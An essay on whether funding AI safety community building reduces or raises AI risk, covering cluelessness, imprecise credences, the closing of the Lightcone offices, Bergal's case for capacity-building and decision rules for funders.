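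An example he gave in the comments resembles the multiplier argument for community building. Suppose you have a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, working on X saves an expected 100 lives and working on Y saves an expected 1,000. But if each person you save has a 1% chance of working on the remaining problem, with the same odds as you, then solving X puts about ten more people to work on Y, and together they have about a 1% chance of solving it.

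Karnofsky concluded that X was about ten times better than Y. He seems to have forgotten that you have only a 10% chance of solving X. With that included, X is worth about 1,100 lives and Y about 1,000, so they are nearly equal. Still, the indirect effects make X eleven times as valuable as it first appeared.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that indirect effects are usually roughly proportional to direct ones, which would leave most rankings unchanged. He later accepted that the example could apply to all-or-nothing efforts whose success would change the world, such as preventing an AI catastrophe. Toby Ord objected that indirect effects, even if good, could be tiny.

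People disagree about whether the indirect effects of community building are good. Nearly all of its effects are indirect, since a course on AI safety does little direct good beyond what its students enjoy or learn. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) suggested handling uncertainty by choosing activities that seem good in many scenarios, and gave promoting effective altruism as an example. That now looks like a less safe choice, after Bankman-Fried's fraud and his investment in Anthropic.

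### Two kinds of cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are almost entirely clueless about the consequences of our actions, which is a problem for any theory that judges actions by their consequences. Greaves illustrates this cluelessness in *Cluelessness* (2016) with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive, and those children will affect the world for the rest of their lives.

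These effects don't fade with time, and they probably don't cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will typically be about +80 or −80. The unforeseen consequences of helping the old lady are therefore likely to matter more than the help itself.

Greaves thinks this should not stop anyone from helping. For every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping does. So the unforeseen effects, though probably large, don't change the difference in expected value between helping and not helping. She calls this *simple* cluelessness.

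Greaves's argument depends on some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when we have no evidence favouring one possibility over another. Lenman rejects that principle because it can give inconsistent probabilities. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, you could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one tenth (one of ten colours). Greaves answers that a restricted version must be right, since even ordinary medical statistics rely on something like it.

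*Complex* cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when there are some reasons to expect one action to have much better indirect effects than another, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is distributing bednets, which saves children but may also change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few, and these arguments are not symmetrical. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between the two kinds fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

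Community building involves both kinds. A student retreat may hold up traffic and so change who is born, but cancelling the retreat could do that just as easily. The retreat may also persuade a mathematician to work on AI safety, or introduce her to someone with whom she starts an AI company. Cancelling it has no similar tendency to cause either outcome. Both outcomes are systematic effects of bringing able people together to talk about powerful AI, so we can't assume they cancel out.

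### One probability or many

Suppose a programme's net effect could lie anywhere from −0.3 to +0.5 percentage points of risk reduction. A funder who thinks every value in that range is equally likely calculates an expected value of +0.1 and funds the programme, despite a 37.5% chance that it does harm.

But she may have no good reason to treat every value as equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, consider only the two extremes and let q be the probability of the good one. The expected risk reduction is then

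**0.5q − 0.3(1 − q) = 0.8q − 0.3**

| q | Expected risk reduction |
|---|---|
| 25% | −0.10 points |
| 37.5% | 0 |
| 50% | +0.10 points |
| 60% | +0.18 points |

If the evidence supports any q between 25% and 60%, reasonable people can disagree about whether the programme is worth running. Someone who won't choose a single figure in such cases has what philosophers call *imprecise credences*. She keeps the whole set of reasonable probabilities and needs a rule for acting on it.

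Greaves compares three such rules. A liberal rule permits any option unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set, so here it permits both funding the programme and refusing. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better under any of them, so it forbids both. The third rule makes it indeterminate whether funding the programme is permissible. She thinks the third rule best captures why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

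None of the three settles what a funder should do. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that many of effective altruists' priority rankings are hard to reconcile with the liberal rule, also known as the maximality rule. The rule is also insensitive to modest improvements. If better teaching added 0.05 points to every figure in the table, the range would run from −0.05 to +0.23, and the rule would still permit both choices.

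Greaves takes seriously the possibility that a rational person should settle on one probability and act on it. She also points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage these decisions without paralysis. Grantmakers also have to decide, since refusing a grant is a choice with unknown effects too. But a funder who picks q = 50% should remember that someone with the same evidence could reasonably pick 30% and refuse.

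### Effects nobody has thought of

The example assumes that we can list what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't conceive of many of the relevant futures. He thinks expected values should therefore be intervals, and that these are so wide that we can't say any strategy is better than another from an impartial point of view. In his view, intuition doesn't help much, partly because people keep discovering considerations that make a seemingly good action look bad.

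At the 2010 Singularity Summit, a guest met an investor, then started a company and sold it to Google, which frightened two other people into starting a rival. Someone judging the summit at the time would probably have asked whether its talks taught people about AI risk, and would have been unlikely to consider that it could lead to these events.

If DiGiovanni is right, his argument applies equally to bednets and to closing a fellowship, so it gives no special reason to stop community building. *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* also says that the argument doesn't make everything pointless, because only impartial altruism stops guiding action. A funder could still have other reasons to refuse a grant, such as not wanting to pay for something she considers reckless.

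*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (2026) said that the argument had received little public response and no definitive critique. Some critics have since replied that the argument's standard for a justified preference is too strict. Others say that people should act as if they had precise probabilities even when they can't state them.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous contest entry, explains the two versions of this approach. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear.

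Both versions of bracketing can produce circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though Kollin and colleagues offer a way to stop someone exploiting this to take your money. They also say that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. For an AI safety course, bracketing would probably leave little to count except the benefits to the students themselves, so a funder who accepted it would buy bednets instead. It therefore doesn't help much if the funder has already decided to spend the money on AI.

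### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, ran an office in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023 for people working on existential risk and on effective altruist and rationalist projects. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published their messages explaining the decision to close the office to the people who worked there.

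The office cost about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 in food and drink and $5,000 in contractors' time. Staff time added about $75,000 a year, for a total of roughly $1.4 million a year. The office was used by 500 to 600 people, including guests and people who came only for parties. Over 100 had more or less permanent access, and three organisations had their main office there.

Oliver Habryka had believed that the rationalist and effective altruist communities were roughly on track to solve important problems, and that helping them grow was therefore valuable. He had begun to doubt this before FTX collapsed, and the collapse greatly increased his doubts. He saw FTX's fraud as an extreme case of a wider willingness to mislead people for the greater good. He also thought that the communities had helped to found the three leading AI companies, that RLHF had attracted investment, and that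 talking about AI risk had mostly made people more eager to build AI. Anthropic's plan worried him because it relied on trusting the company's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders.

Some of his reasons had little to do with acceleration. He regretted giving in to pressure to exclude interesting but awkward people, and influential people had asked him to remove LessWrong posts that he considered harmless. He also suspected that he was partly rationalising his dislike of his social circle becoming more professional.

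His colleague Ben Pace had more practical complaints. Lightcone was also developing a second site, and supervising both took too much time. It was hard to experiment with an office once people depended on it, and he saw few new collaborations except between people who already knew each other well. He had also admitted many people because of their good standing in the community, even when he doubted their motives or their work.

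Readers raised several objections:

- The founding of OpenAI years earlier said little about the effects of an office in 2023. Habryka answered that causing people to work at OpenAI and Anthropic had been "a huge component" of what the office did.
- A bad community can still contain good projects, and Lightcone could have chosen its guests more carefully. The reply was that the office had tried to serve the whole community, much as a recruitment department serves a whole company, so it shared responsibility for what the rest did.
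- The messages listed many harms and hardly any benefits.
- If AI is easier to align than Habryka thought, the researchers he supported may have done a great deal of good. Another reader pointed out that this alone wouldn't show that Lightcone had helped.
- The money could have supported more people elsewhere. One reader guessed that the office added the equivalent of 10 full-time researchers, while the same money could pay for 50 in Europe. He had apparently counted the yearly staff cost as a monthly one, and correcting this reduces the 50 to about 31. Someone answered that people given free money mostly produce little of value unless they already have good projects.

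Habryka's reply about OpenAI and Anthropic is the most relevant to AI timelines, but he gave no numbers. If the office caused 20 people to take capabilities jobs, the earlier formula for recruits implies that it sped up transformative AI by about 18 hours. Any serious harm would therefore have to come mainly from rarer events, such as a visitor founding an AI company, or from the office making such companies more respectable.

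The closure is also weaker evidence against community building than it first appears. By early 2025 Lightcone was giving priority to Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, and a reader asked what had changed. The answer was that Lighthaven charges for most things, mainly hosts events, brings in people from outside the community and has only 10 to 20 permanent residents. Lightcone now wanted more control over whom it supported, but it hadn't decided that bringing people together was bad.

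### Bergal's case for doing more

In March 2026, Asya Bergal argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the field should do much more of this work. Her strongest claim is that many people about to join established groups such as METR, GovAI or Anthropic's safety teams could start a community-building organisation, or join one early, and would have more impact if they did.

Besides the multiplier argument and her team's surveys, she gives practical reasons. Newcomers often do useful work within a year, so the programmes still make sense if transformative AI is close. Events and courses can change careers without being exceptionally good, whereas most writing and video reaches few people. She also wants workshops for policymakers and journalists, and events where people who disagree about AI can meet.

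A reader added that funding will soon be much easier to find because of donors from Anthropic. The field will then run short of good people and projects to fund, and community building supplies both. However, a funder whose wealth comes from Anthropic shares might be a poor judge of whether the company's growth is dangerous.

Bergal asked four people outside her team for their views, and all four were favourable. Two of them work for Coefficient Giving, as she does. She accepts that programmes can misrepresent ideas, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give influence to people who make things worse. She says she has heard arguments for a more negative view but mostly leaves them out.

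The main reply to worries about acceleration is that AI now attracts so much other money and talent that one more programme hardly affects it. Her team gave away a little over $150 million in 2025, about 0.02% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Even if all of that money had gone into building AI, it would have sped AI up by little more than an hour, according to the simple model used earlier for ChatGPT.

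That is a good reason to expect the *average* effect to be small, but a weaker reason to expect a small effect from the rare participants who start a company or bring in a large investor. The benefit of one more programme is also shrinking as more people enter AI safety, though probably more slowly, since the field is still tiny compared with the industry.

Bergal and Habryka disagree most clearly about places like Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that hosts safety organisations and visiting researchers. Bergal used her essay to advertise Constellation's vacancy for a chief executive, because she thought the centre could be very valuable for bringing together researchers, policymakers and staff from AI companies. Habryka had closed a similar office partly because of the people it brought together. A forecast of where Constellation's visitors will work would help to settle the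 disagreement, but neither has published one.

### Habryka's test

Habryka's rough test is whether the places a programme sends people mostly reward them for building powerful AI and gaining personal power, or for helping others understand the situation accurately. He called it the best short test he had, but not a complete one.

The test looks at employers' incentives, so it can give a different answer from a count of safety jobs:

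| Programme | In its favour | Against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Members discuss the risks before they have an employer to please | Organisers may treat a job at an AI company as the greatest success | Depends on the organisers |
| Research fellowship | Some graduates work independently or test companies' models | Others join companies that profit from more powerful AI | Mixed, even if nearly all do safety research |
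| Policy fellowship | Fellows explain AI to officials who have no stake in selling it | Government jobs bring personal power, and some fellows later join AI companies | Good if fellows can give unwelcome advice |

You can't judge a programme's net effect from its type alone. Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu both belonged to Harvard's student group, but Kaufman went to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, while Wu joined OpenAI's alignment team. Habryka's test would favour Kaufman's move and raise doubts about Wu's.

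A reader of Bergal's essay quoted an analysis of alumni of MATS, a research fellowship, in which 49% worked or interned on alignment or control, another 29% did independent alignment research, and only 1.4% worked on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is 35 safety jobs for each capabilities job. The earlier figure of 8 to 1 came from longer-term career data. Both ratios look good, but Habryka's test also requires knowing how many of the safety jobs are at AI companies, which MATS doesn't publish.

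A policy fellowship can pass the test and still do harm, because a well-informed official may decide that her country has to build powerful AI first. Helping people understand AI can also do harm. Bergal lists *Situational Awareness* among recent popular work on AI safety. The essay explained a possible future to many readers, and some of them responded by giving its author money to invest in the AI boom.

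The test can also be too strict. It would count against jobs that protect OpenAI's models from theft, which are probably worth filling. A funder could reasonably treat a bad result as a reason to look more closely at a programme, not to close it. The test's main advantage is that a funder can apply it before a programme starts, by asking who hires the graduates, who pays for the course and whose approval participants want. Habryka also offered to register predictions about which kinds of programme will turn out badly, so people could check whether his test works.

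### Rules for a funder

Funders should judge programmes separately. Suppose one programme reduces risk by 0.02 points, a second reduces it by 0.01, and a third raises it by 0.04. Together they raise risk by 0.01 points, but closing only the third would be better than closing all three. Even someone who thinks the movements have done more harm than good should therefore want to know which programmes caused the harm.

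A funder should also write down in advance what would make her stop. For a fellowship, she might decide to stop if, after two years, graduates have taken more than one capabilities job for every two safety jobs, or if a graduate uses the programme's contacts to start a capabilities company. The earlier estimate that one safety researcher offsets about 20 capabilities researchers would allow a far looser ratio, but the strict one leaves room for that estimate to be badly wrong. Habryka wrote out his doubts about the office in October 2022 but gave no such threshold, and Bergal doesn't say what evidence would change her mind about capacity-building. Without stated thresholds, outsiders can't easily tell whether they are responding to evidence or to a change of mood.

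Reversible steps are particularly valuable when the sign is uncertain. Take the programme that would reduce risk by 0.5 points or increase it by 0.3, and suppose the funder can run a tenth of it first. If the trial reveals which kind of programme it is, she continues only if it is the good kind, so the harm is at most 0.03 points:

| q | Whole programme at once | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.10 points | +0.10 points |
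| 50% | +0.10 points | +0.24 points |
| 60% | +0.18 points | +0.29 points |

Going ahead with the trial is now favoured under every reasonable probability, so even a rule that requires them all to agree gives an answer. In practice, a trial reveals less than this and delays the benefits. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that gathering information before acting usually helps, but may not when credences are imprecise or when other people respond to the information. For example, an AI company might hear that a trial succeeded and start recruiting its graduates.

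Keeping the option to leave can also be expensive. Lightcone paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to, or about $23,000 a month extra, partly so that it could leave its office within two months. This let it close the office soon after losing confidence in it.

A small trial will almost never detect the one participant in several hundred who founds an AI company, and closing the programme afterwards won't stop that company. Funders can limit this risk only by choosing what to support from the start. For example, they could refuse to invest in new AI developers and decline to introduce founders to other investors.
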